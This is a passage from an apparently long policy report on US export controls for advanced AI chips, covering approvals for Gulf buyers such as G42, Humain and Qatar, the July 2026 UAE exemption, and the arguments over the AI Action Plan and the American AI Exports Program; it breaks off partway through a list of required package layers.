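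It is unclear what counts as one GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a board with one Grace central processor and two Blackwell Ultra GPUs, but people in the industry also use it for a single GPU. Soliman's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt works out to 2,000 watts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, which is about right for one GPU and far too little for two. The Commerce Department also referred to "chips" rather than boards, so one GPU is the more likely meaning.

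Nvidia's specifications list about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity for each of these GPUs. Multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 60,000. The 8-bit and 16-bit figures both come to about 40,000, but BIS uses the highest score. By comparison, an A100 has a TPP of about 5,000.

| Approval or plan | Stated amount | Approximate TPP | Approximate H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
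| Microsoft in the UAE, Biden-era licenses | 21,500 A100s | 107 million | 6,800 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | 60,400 A100s | 302 million | 19,000 |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
| Reported UAE allowance, each year | 500,000 chips | 30 billion, if all were GB300s | 1.9 million |

G42's approval alone was therefore about 2.7 times the January 2025 framework's country cap of 790 million TPP. If a GB300 means a board with two GPUs, the approval was 5.3 times the cap. TPP somewhat overstates the chip's value for training, which mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. At the lower score of 40,000, the approval was still about 1.8 times the cap.

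The quota for a national validated end user is probably a better comparison than the country cap, which applied to companies that BIS had not vetted. G42 would have tried to get that status under the framework, with a quota of 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 4.27 billion a year later. The November approval falls between those figures, so the Trump administration gave G42 roughly what the Biden administration had been prepared to give a vetted Emirati company. The bigger change was in the terms, which the framework published in 19 paragraphs but which are secret in G42's license.

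The approvals were small next to the companies' plans. By Soliman's ratio, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's power capacity, and Humain had permission for less than 6% of the 600,000 chips it said it would buy. Soliman thought the approvals mattered mainly as a precedent for larger ones. A small first license also let BIS see how the companies behaved before it approved more.

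### What is known about the conditions

The Commerce Department said the November approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. This suggests some details were still open when the department announced the approvals. Microsoft's terms are also unclear. Smith called them "very strict conditions", and the company described the September 2025 terms as "updated and stringent".

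Most of the public detail comes from the UAE and G42. The UAE's ambassador in Washington described a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati companies that buy controlled American technology. His 2025 *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* promised extensive physical security and cybersecurity protocols, regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. In a release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said its new chips would operate under this system. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the system's controls align with principles from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security measures.

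FedRAMP High, the standard in the Biden framework, draws its requirements from the same catalog, but it requires operators to implement several hundred specific controls. Following the catalog's "principles" could mean implementing all of those controls or only some of them. The UAE and G42 have not said who audits the system, how often, or what happens if it fails an audit.

In February 2026, G42 announced a second layer of checks to address a longstanding American worry that China could get advanced technology through the Gulf, according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). G42 says the system will verify where its chips are and who physically controls them, and show regulators how customers use them. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as a pilot called the "Common Operating Picture." It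 is supposed to track every job on the cluster cryptographically, down to each token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes), and confirm in real time that only authorized customers have access.

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg praised the system on February 24, 2026, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026). He called it voluntary, which implies that G42's licenses did not originally require it. But G42's November release said the licenses built on a "common operating picture" that the two countries had developed together, so BIS may have expected something like it.

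If the system works as described, American officials would learn much more than a chip's location, and more than they would have under the Biden framework, which called for a chip count every six months. But a Chinese developer that rents computing time through a front company in Singapore would show up as an authorized customer if G42 had accepted its papers. Because G42 runs the system that monitors it, officials would also need an independent way to confirm that the records are complete. Neither G42 nor the US government has published a technical design or an outside test.

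G42's agreement with Microsoft provides some further protection. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement binds the companies, not the governments, though the companies consulted the US and UAE governments on the draft. It covers physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, customer checks and "responsible AI". The responsible AI commitment is the closest thing to a safety condition in any of the Gulf arrangements, but Microsoft has not said whether it requires G42 to test models for dangerous abilities.

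The official accounts are also unclear about who will operate the data centers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the UAE data centers, while his department's announcement said that G42 would build the campus and operate it "in partnership with" American companies. The announcement reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE, but the November approval let G42 buy its own chips, and Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 both owns and uses. G42 could still meet the announcement's terms as an approved cloud provider, but Lutnick's description was stricter.

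Restrictions on Chinese hardware and customers are mostly private too. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal and others, says G42 agreed to stop working with China altogether while preparing the Microsoft deal. The Commerce Department's November statement does not mention Chinese equipment or customers, though BIS's May 2025 guidance gives G42 and Humain a separate reason to avoid Huawei's AI chips.

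### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, before G42's first chips had arrived. ServerNews reported that Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and affected a third in Bahrain. A strike that started a fire disrupted Amazon's cloud service in the UAE. Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE.

Guards and windowless server rooms do not protect a data center from drones, and a 10-square-mile campus is hard to hide. The war also strengthened the case for the framework's 7% limit per country, which had looked somewhat arbitrary in January 2025. An American cloud company within that limit could lose all its data centers in the UAE and still have at least 93% of its capacity.

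Even so, the companies did not publicly cut back their plans. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way. In October, Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said the company remained committed to the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia earns money from these plans, so its assurance is weak evidence, but companies also placed new orders after the attacks.

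The timetable for Stargate UAE has apparently held. In May 2025 the ambassador promised 200 megawatts in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave that target in late October 2026. The UAE Embassy's website gives a figure of 500 megawatts for the same year, but not Stargate's share of it.

The Iran war brought the UAE closer to Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported that the country had helped the American campaign and then gained wider access to chips. The Jerusalem Post covered that report under the headline *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in the operation when it changed the country's export status in July.

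### The July 2026 exemption

The rule took effect on July 10. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS took the UAE off two lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical or biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, a list of close partners. That would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips altogether. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved buyers:

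- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

These buyers can import advanced chips in any quantity. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, have no formal role in that decision.

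BIS did not include a security standard, a reporting schedule or an audit requirement for the exempt buyers. It relied on the UAE's own export controls, an American export control officer stationed in the country, and the bans on dangerous end uses and users, which still apply. Conditions on earlier licenses should still cover the chips shipped under them. New chips need no license, so BIS can no longer attach license conditions to them. It may have private agreements with G42 that serve the same purpose, but it has not mentioned any.

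The exemption applies only if every "end user" is on the approved list. The export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A company that rents G42's chips over the network never receives them, so it may not count as an end user or need to be on the list. BIS did not address this question.

BIS kept some leverage over G42 by setting the approval for G42 and Core42 to expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts first. It wrote that the two companies would have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, but did not explain what that would involve. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, American courts and regulators could reach it more easily, but the people in charge might not change. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that the only items the two companies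 may receive without a license are advanced computing items. The American companies on the list can also import other controlled equipment, such as thermal cameras to guard their sites.

For nine months, G42 could therefore buy as many chips as suppliers would sell it. In November 2025, the Commerce Department had limited G42 to 35,000 chips, on conditions the department described as rigorous. BIS expected the change to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described the rule as a boost to relations with an ally and a source of revenue for American companies.

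### Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need approval

Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade, and Humain still needs licenses. Humain's first announced deployments have been modest. By the end of August 2026, AMD's MI355X chips were running in the kingdom for Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting that quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is to use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the GPUs are GB300s, the order would fit within the November 2025 approval.

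Qatar received a much larger ceiling for chip imports. It signed an AI partnership with the United States on November 24, 2026, and can import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to press reports citing Commerce Department terms. A third would go to the national company Qai and two-thirds to data centers that American companies run, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), which also notes that the security rules are unpublished. By comparison, Reuters reported in 2025 that American operators would get four-fifths of the UAE's chips.

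A change of leadership at Nvidia could affect these plans. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personal ties to Gulf leaders, announced his departure in November 2026. Soliman told Hancock that the agreements between governments would keep the deals in place. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Nvidia to honor its contracts, probably with more attention to how customers use the chips.

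### The arguments over the deals

Supporters argue that the Gulf has electricity and money that American AI companies need. A data center developer in the United States may wait years for a grid connection, while in Abu Dhabi the state can plan the power plants and the campus together. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East who now advises Cisco, has said he doesn't know how the United States could win the AI race without partners that have capital and energy and will reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American data centers.

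The money is already important to the leading developers. The Emirati state investment firm MGX has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. In autumn 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies, while regional funds reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). But Gulf funds invest in American technology because they expect to profit, so some of this money would probably have come without chips in return. An AI developer that relies on a foreign government for capital may also find it hard to refuse that government's requests for computing power.

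The strategic argument for the agreements is that they tie Gulf buyers to American suppliers rather than Chinese ones. Huawei has tried to sell its own AI chips to the UAE, ServerNews reported. Al Otaiba says that his country has chosen American technology and is "not hedging". Once G42 builds its data centers around Nvidia's chips and software, changing suppliers would be slow and expensive. The general argument for keeping American companies' share of foreign markets is stronger in the Gulf than in most places, because these buyers could afford to build a large Chinese-supplied cluster if Huawei had the chips. Huawei had few to spare in 2025, so Washington could have asked for more in return. It arguably did so with G42, which gave up its Chinese business before it received any GB300s.

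Critics worry most about diversion to China. Smuggling is probably the smaller part of that risk. A GB300 rack weighs more than a ton and needs liquid cooling, so a missing one would be easy to notice, and American companies work at many of the sites. Remote access is harder to police, and the main safeguards in the published terms are customer checks and G42's pilot system. Supporters can point out that G42 would risk its exemption, its partnership with Microsoft and the rest of the campus if American officials caught it serving a banned customer. That risk is a strong deterrent to a deliberate policy of helping China, but it would do less to stop individual sales staff from vetting customers carelessly.

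G42 did business with Chinese companies for years, and the UAE still trades heavily with China. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, says the company spent more than two years building a record as a reliable partner. The agreement with Microsoft and Smith's seat on G42's board support his claim because they give an American company some view inside G42. But they also give Microsoft a financial interest in G42's success, so it isn't a neutral inspector.

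Some opponents object to placing so much advanced computing abroad, even with a trusted partner. Models that run in Abu Dhabi need their weights stored there, within reach of another government's security services. The official announcements about the campus emphasize services for the surrounding region, which suggests that it will mostly run finished models. But a gigawatt is enough for a very large training run. The diffusion framework restricted the training of the most advanced models there, while none of the terms made public so far do.

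The administration's answer is the matching pledge, which Xiao described after the November approval: "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US". If the UAE keeps its word, the United States gains at least as much capacity as Abu Dhabi does. But the pledge helps only to the extent that nobody else would have built the American data centers, which is doubtful because developers are already building as fast as they can get chips and power. BIS wrote in the July rule that Emirati access would come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it included no mechanism to ensure that, such as priority for American buyers during a shortage.

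Some supporters of the deals also object to the secrecy of the terms. Soliman, who favors the deals, called the November requirements a "vague mandate" and urged the Commerce Department to publish them so that companies would know what to build and every partner would meet the same standard. In January 2025, BIS published detailed security requirements without naming any site. It could do the same for the Gulf, even if it kept licensing information confidential and withheld full descriptions of data centers' defenses to avoid helping attackers.

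### The Trump family's business with Emirati investors

The most serious allegation about the UAE deals is that Emirati money influenced them. World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family, issues a digital currency called USD1. The Emirati firm MGX used USD1 for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which brought the new currency a lot of business. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article, reported that the July rule also contains one sentence about MGX, in which BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the firm.

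Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt. She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with that deal. The Wall Street Journal reported that the stake was bought for $500 million and that Trump's financial disclosure listed the $263 million as income from selling part of his interest in World Liberty. Warren and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings on whether the investment had affected decisions on chips and arms.

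The White House denies any conflict of interest and says that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Trump said in February 2026 that he had not known about the Emirati investment and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty has also denied any link between the stake and chip policy. CNBC noted that the rule itself contains no evidence that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced the Commerce Department.

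The payments are well documented, but there is no public proof of an exchange. Some facts fit the administration's account. Humain received the same 35,000-chip approval as G42 on the same day, and Qatar later received a far higher ceiling than either. The UAE's help in the war is also a plausible reason for the July upgrade. The rule's sentence about MGX is harder to explain that way. MGX is an investment firm and the only company BIS singled out in the rule for favorable treatment of future license applications. BIS gave no reason for including it.

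## The AI Action Plan and the case for market share

In July 2025, two months after it dropped the diffusion framework, the Trump administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the third, the White House called for selling American AI to as many countries as possible while tightening the controls that keep it from China.

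The plan has no legal force. It only recommends actions, as the military news site Breaking Defense pointed out. Trump signed three executive orders to coincide with the launch, and these put some of the recommendations into effect, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. One created the American AI Exports Program, another covered data center permits, and the third dealt with political bias in AI that federal agencies buy. None of them covered chip enforcement, chipmaking tools or model testing.

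### The export recommendation

The White House wanted any country that joined an American-led AI alliance to be able to buy the "full AI technology stack", meaning everything from chips and models to finished applications and the technical standards they follow. It warned that if the United States didn't meet these countries' demand, they would turn to its rivals and could become dependent on them.

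Under the recommendation, groups of companies would propose packages to the Commerce Department, which would select some of them. Several agencies would help close the deals: the State Department, the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the Trade and Development Agency, and an interagency body called the Economic Diplomacy Action Group. Most of these agencies offer money or diplomatic help, so the government would be supporting the exports as well as permitting them.

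The deals also had to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", which the White House did not specify. The Commerce Department could have reused the diffusion framework's 19 paragraphs of conditions or written much lighter ones.

### The control recommendations

To enforce the existing chip rules, the White House recommended that the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to find out where chips were being diverted. The department would then check more buyers in those countries, especially where BIS had no officer. Agencies would also "explore" location verification, which uses features of the chips to confirm that they are not in a forbidden country.

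The White House called for new export controls on the "sub-systems" used in chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies restrict sales of major chipmaking systems to China, but not of many of their components, so a Chinese company that cannot import a finished machine may be able to import the components and build its own.

American controls achieve little if a Dutch or Japanese company fills the order that an American company had to refuse, so the White House wanted allies to adopt matching controls. It suggested using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against allies that undercut American controls.

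The plan also called for new technical standards for military and intelligence data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable foreign governments. It recommended only that agencies help commercial developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. It did not bring back the diffusion framework's security standards for large chip purchases abroad.

The main safety measure was testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would work with developers to find out whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models for backdoors. The White House did not make testing a condition of joining an export package.

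### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public records as of August 27, 2026. Agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33. It counted a recommendation as complete if an agency had produced the relevant public document or program, a fairly lenient standard. The table combines these findings with other evidence from 2025 and 2026.

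| Recommendation | Legal form | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack export packages | Recommendation, then Executive Order 14320 | 78 applications, but no package publicly selected by late August 2026 |
| Location checks on chips | Recommendation to "explore" | Bills in Congress would make checks compulsory |
| Joint enforcement with intelligence agencies | Recommendation | No details on implementation as of September 2025 |
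| Controls on chipmaking sub-systems | Recommendation | No major revision of chipmaking controls by late August 2026 |
| Matching controls by allies | Recommendation | 35 countries signed a broader statement on AI in June 2026 |
| High-security data centers | Recommendation, then a presidential memorandum ordering a roadmap | First draft of a federal guide to threats and security gaps |
| Testing of advanced models | Recommendation | CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models |

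The 35 countries signed their statement at a summit of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains. In the statement, which covered minerals, infrastructure security and common standards, they did not promise to copy American export controls.

The joint enforcement effort may have stalled because the Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them. Chung (2025) notes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that the department's promotion side regularly objects to broad controls. Chung, a former intelligence officer, thought that even ten intelligence staff inside BIS would make a real difference.

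China can also retaliate. In September 2025, the administration extended its controls to foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later, Beijing threatened to claim control over products anywhere in the world that contained Chinese rare earths, and Washington then suspended the new rule for a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that strongly supports the export program, recounts this episode in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*.

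None of the plan's enforcement recommendations dealt with renting chips over a network, so BIS went further than the plan when it addressed such rentals in November 2026.

### The argument in four steps

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued for exports in June 2025, saying that Washington tends to restrict technology while Silicon Valley companies win by getting other people to adopt theirs. He said that if American technology made up 80% of the world's computing power in five years, "that's winning in my view" (MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*). On another occasion, he said that if Huawei had 80%, "we did something very, very wrong" (Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*). His colleague Sriram Krishnan also said that "the metric is market share" (Axios' *How the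 White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025).

Their argument, with some details that supporters outside government have added, goes roughly like this:

1. Other countries will buy AI systems from someone, and if American companies can't supply them, Chinese companies will.
2. Buyers who build on American chips and software will stay with them, because changing is expensive.
3. Sales pay for the next generation of American research and take revenue away from Huawei.
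4. The most widely used products become the standard, which brings in more buyers.

In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, Sacks said that restricting China "makes sense", but that the United States should "saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves". A commentator in the Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* goes further and wants Nvidia to sell its older chips in China too, to take customers from Huawei.

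### How many chips Huawei can make and export

The first step in the case for market share depends on Huawei's ability to fill the orders. Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee estimates from IFP that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American chipmakers. Counting only these two sources, American chips would make up 98% to 99% of the year's new computing power. This leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and chips already in use, but it suggests that the United States had passed Sacks's 80% target before the export program sold anything.

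Other estimates also show Huawei behind its American competitors. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest chips in a year, with less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* assumed Huawei would make far more chips, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that it would fall short. Lower chip quality is part of the reason. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best.

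Most of these estimates come from people who favor strict controls, so Huawei's conduct is useful evidence. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia. If the 750,000 figure is about right, that project alone would take more than a fifth of a year's production.

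Huawei is looking for foreign customers. Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that the company is only studying whether to use Ascend chips in its cloud service there. Сизов (2026) reported in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that Huawei is also bidding to build an AI data center for Egypt's government, and that Trump's team has been working on a counteroffer.

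Malaysia is the most important case. In September 2026, its government was leaning toward Huawei for a national AI project worth about $494 million (Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026)). It had not signed anything. No foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones (Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026)). BIS named the chip under consideration, the Ascend 910C, in its May 2025 guidance. The project is fairly small. At $27,000 each, the price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, its whole budget would buy about 18,000 Nvidia H200s.

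Malaysia doesn't fit the first step of the market-share argument well. Most chip shipments there needed no American license in mid-2026, so the government could have bought from Nvidia. But it wants more control over national data, and its prime minister has said the country should be more than a consumer of foreign technology. More American supply would not remove those concerns. The argument's supporters could reply that Washington gave Malaysia reason to doubt American supply, first with the country caps and then with a 2025 draft rule aimed at Malaysia and Thailand.

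They can also argue that today's shortage will not last. Huawei plans new chips for 2027 and 2028, each twice as powerful as the last, and will soon be able to link up to 100,000 in a cluster. Countries that choose a supplier now may keep it for a long time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts much of this in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), which describes a "narrow window" for American exporters. But CNAS gives export controls much of the credit for that window, because China has kept its limited production for its own market.

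Supporters and critics of the export drive therefore agree on stricter controls on chipmaking tools. The America First Policy Institute wants to ban sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on chips. China used these machines to make its first 7- and 5-nanometer AI chips, and the dominant supplier, the Dutch company ASML, made 70% of its 2024 sales of them to China. If the aim is to keep Huawei out of foreign markets, stricter controls on these tools would probably do more than a few extra US sales to countries Huawei can barely supply.

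### Whether buyers switch

Software provides the best evidence for the second step. AI developers write most of their programs with tools that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software. PyTorch, the most popular machine learning library, is built on it. A company that moves to Huawei chips has to adapt its programs, retrain engineers and risk slowdowns or failures.

The largest Chinese companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, are switching anyway, moving money they had set aside for Nvidia to domestic chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). The buyers had little choice, since Washington restricted what they could buy and Beijing told them in 2025 to stop buying Nvidia chips. They also have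 thousands of skilled engineers. A ministry in Cairo doesn't have the same pressure or staff, so it would probably find switching harder.

Even in China, the switch to domestic chips is incomplete. Leading developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use more domestic chips to run them. Running a model is simpler than training one, so switching chips is easier for that work. This matters for the export program because most foreign buyers will mainly want to run models that someone else has trained.

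Opponents of export controls see the Chinese shift as proof that they are right. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* argues that the 2022 controls sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. That is probably true in part, but Beijing had strong reasons to want its own chips anyway. It has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips even when Washington allowed the sale.

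Buyers can also anticipate a lock-in strategy. CNAS wants the program to secure a lasting advantage for American exporters, but also advises those exporters to use standards that let customers change vendors, because many governments fear dependence on American companies. These goals conflict, since a system that is easy to leave will be easier to sell in Malaysia but will create less of the loyalty that Sacks's argument depends on.

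### Revenue during a shortage

Foreign sales matter to American chipmakers over the long run. The America First Policy Institute says these companies earn about three-quarters of their revenue abroad. AI chips are more concentrated at home. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

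The third step is weaker when factories cannot meet demand. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) found that chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI capacity. TSMC said in late 2025 that demand for its advanced production was about three times what it could supply, and new factories take years to build. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes anyway, an export sale changes who gets the chip but adds little to Nvidia's research budget.

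Krishnan also argues that American chip sales in China take revenue from Huawei. This works only if Huawei is left with chips it would otherwise have sold. In 2026 Huawei could not meet demand and was raising prices, so more Nvidia chips in China would probably have reduced its profit margin somewhat but taken few of its sales. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, objects that American chips also help Chinese companies build better models, which compete with American ones.

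The Institute for Progress examined whether H200 sales to China would leave fewer chips for American buyers. It found only weak evidence that selling chips already in stock would do so. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Making new H200s for China could reduce the supply of Nvidia's newer B200, because both chips use the same type of memory. The Institute for Progress calculated that if memory supply is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has roughly 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power (0.75 × 2.3) for every unit China gained. Nvidia faced this trade-off in March 2026, when it moved factory capacity from H200s for China to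 its next generation of chips for American customers. BIS now requires exporters to China to certify that a sale will not reduce supply for American customers.

Chips sold to the Gulf come from the same factories, but American companies may still use them. A GB300 in Microsoft's Abu Dhabi data center serves an American company, while one that Humain rents to Saudi customers does not. CNAS supports large exports to allies because American AI companies need data center space abroad. This argument was very strong when electricity was the main constraint. Now that chips are scarcer than power, a site in Abu Dhabi adds less because the developer still has to find chips for it.

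CNAS concludes that the shortage has given the United States more leverage, which it could use to insist on security conditions. Even the America First Policy Institute, which worries much more about market share, wants location checks, customer screening and American-approved operators for exported data centers. The market-share argument supports dropping these conditions only if Huawei can offer a real alternative without them.

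### Chinese models on American chips

The fourth step is that the technology that sells most widely becomes the standard. The America First Policy Institute's example is mobile phones, where the European GSM standard beat a technically better American one because more companies adopted it. But GSM was open to many manufacturers, and Huawei became a major supplier of GSM equipment, so setting the standard did not reserve the market for European companies.

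AI has a similar weakness, because the chip and the model can come from different countries. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it on Nvidia hardware. CNAS found that such models outperform American alternatives in many languages, including some that few people speak. In 2025, Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones. The America First Policy Institute says that over 40% of African smartphone users now get a Chinese model by default. It also cites research that puts Chinese open models' share in the United States as high as 30%.

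This leaves the administration with two different measures of success. Sacks spoke of computing power, so a Kenyan company running Alibaba's model on Nvidia chips would count as an American customer. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, and if those were counted by model, the same company would count as a Chinese customer. Chips that add to America's share of computing power can also benefit Chinese companies. ByteDance, one of China's leading AI companies, has used a data center in Malaysia with 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

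Supporters can answer that American companies still sell the hardware, which is better than losing the markets for both hardware and models. That is true for now, but chip sales may come to depend on which models customers use. DeepSeek already runs its latest models on Huawei's newest chips. If those chips run DeepSeek well, a foreign company that has built its products around DeepSeek can later switch to Huawei hardware much more easily.

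Full-stack packages partly address this by putting American models on American chips from the start, but a customer could later download a different model and switch to it. The America First Policy Institute suggests that exporters could be required to run American models, and that BIS could use features of Nvidia's chips to verify which model is in use. Such a rule would mostly protect sales, though it could also keep some untrusted models out of exported data centers.

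## The American AI Exports Program

President Trump carried out the AI Action Plan's main export recommendation in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack." He told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete AI system and the government helps them sell it. The department chose its first 33 packages in November 2026. The program's terms are published, unlike those of the Gulf licenses, so outsiders can see what the government asked of the companies it was promoting.

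Under the order, each proposal had to describe the parts of the package, the target countries, an operating model and the federal help the companies wanted, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal documents. Companies also had to comply with export controls, American limits on investment in sensitive foreign technology, and BIS's policies on end users. They already had to follow these rules, so the order added no protection for chips or models.

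### Comments before the rules

Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reported that companies accepted into the program would get federal loans, government investment and faster export licensing. On October 28, 2025, the Commerce Department published a request for information in the Federal Register (2025). The department asked how companies should form groups, which markets mattered, how national security rules should apply and how officials should judge proposals. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted 15 more days to answer, and the department moved the deadline to December 13, according to Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025).

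In its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, urged the department to make clear that the program should help companies export AI and not act as a gatekeeper.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted the department to steer the program toward safer kinds of export. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that packages include cloud services run by American companies, ideally prioritizing these services for countries that are not close allies. An American operator keeps control of the chips and can cut off a customer, which is much harder after a sale. IFP also warned that packages the size of a data center would exclude many developing countries.

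The department adopted part of IFP's advice. It counted cloud services as hardware in its rules, but it did not give American-operated services priority over chip sales.

### What a package must contain

Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30, 2026. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The International Trade Administration is the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that has a package ready to sell but does not need a buyer yet. Its package must cover five layers:

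1. hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. tools that prepare and label data
3. the AI models themselves
4. cybersecurity to protect the models and the systems built on them
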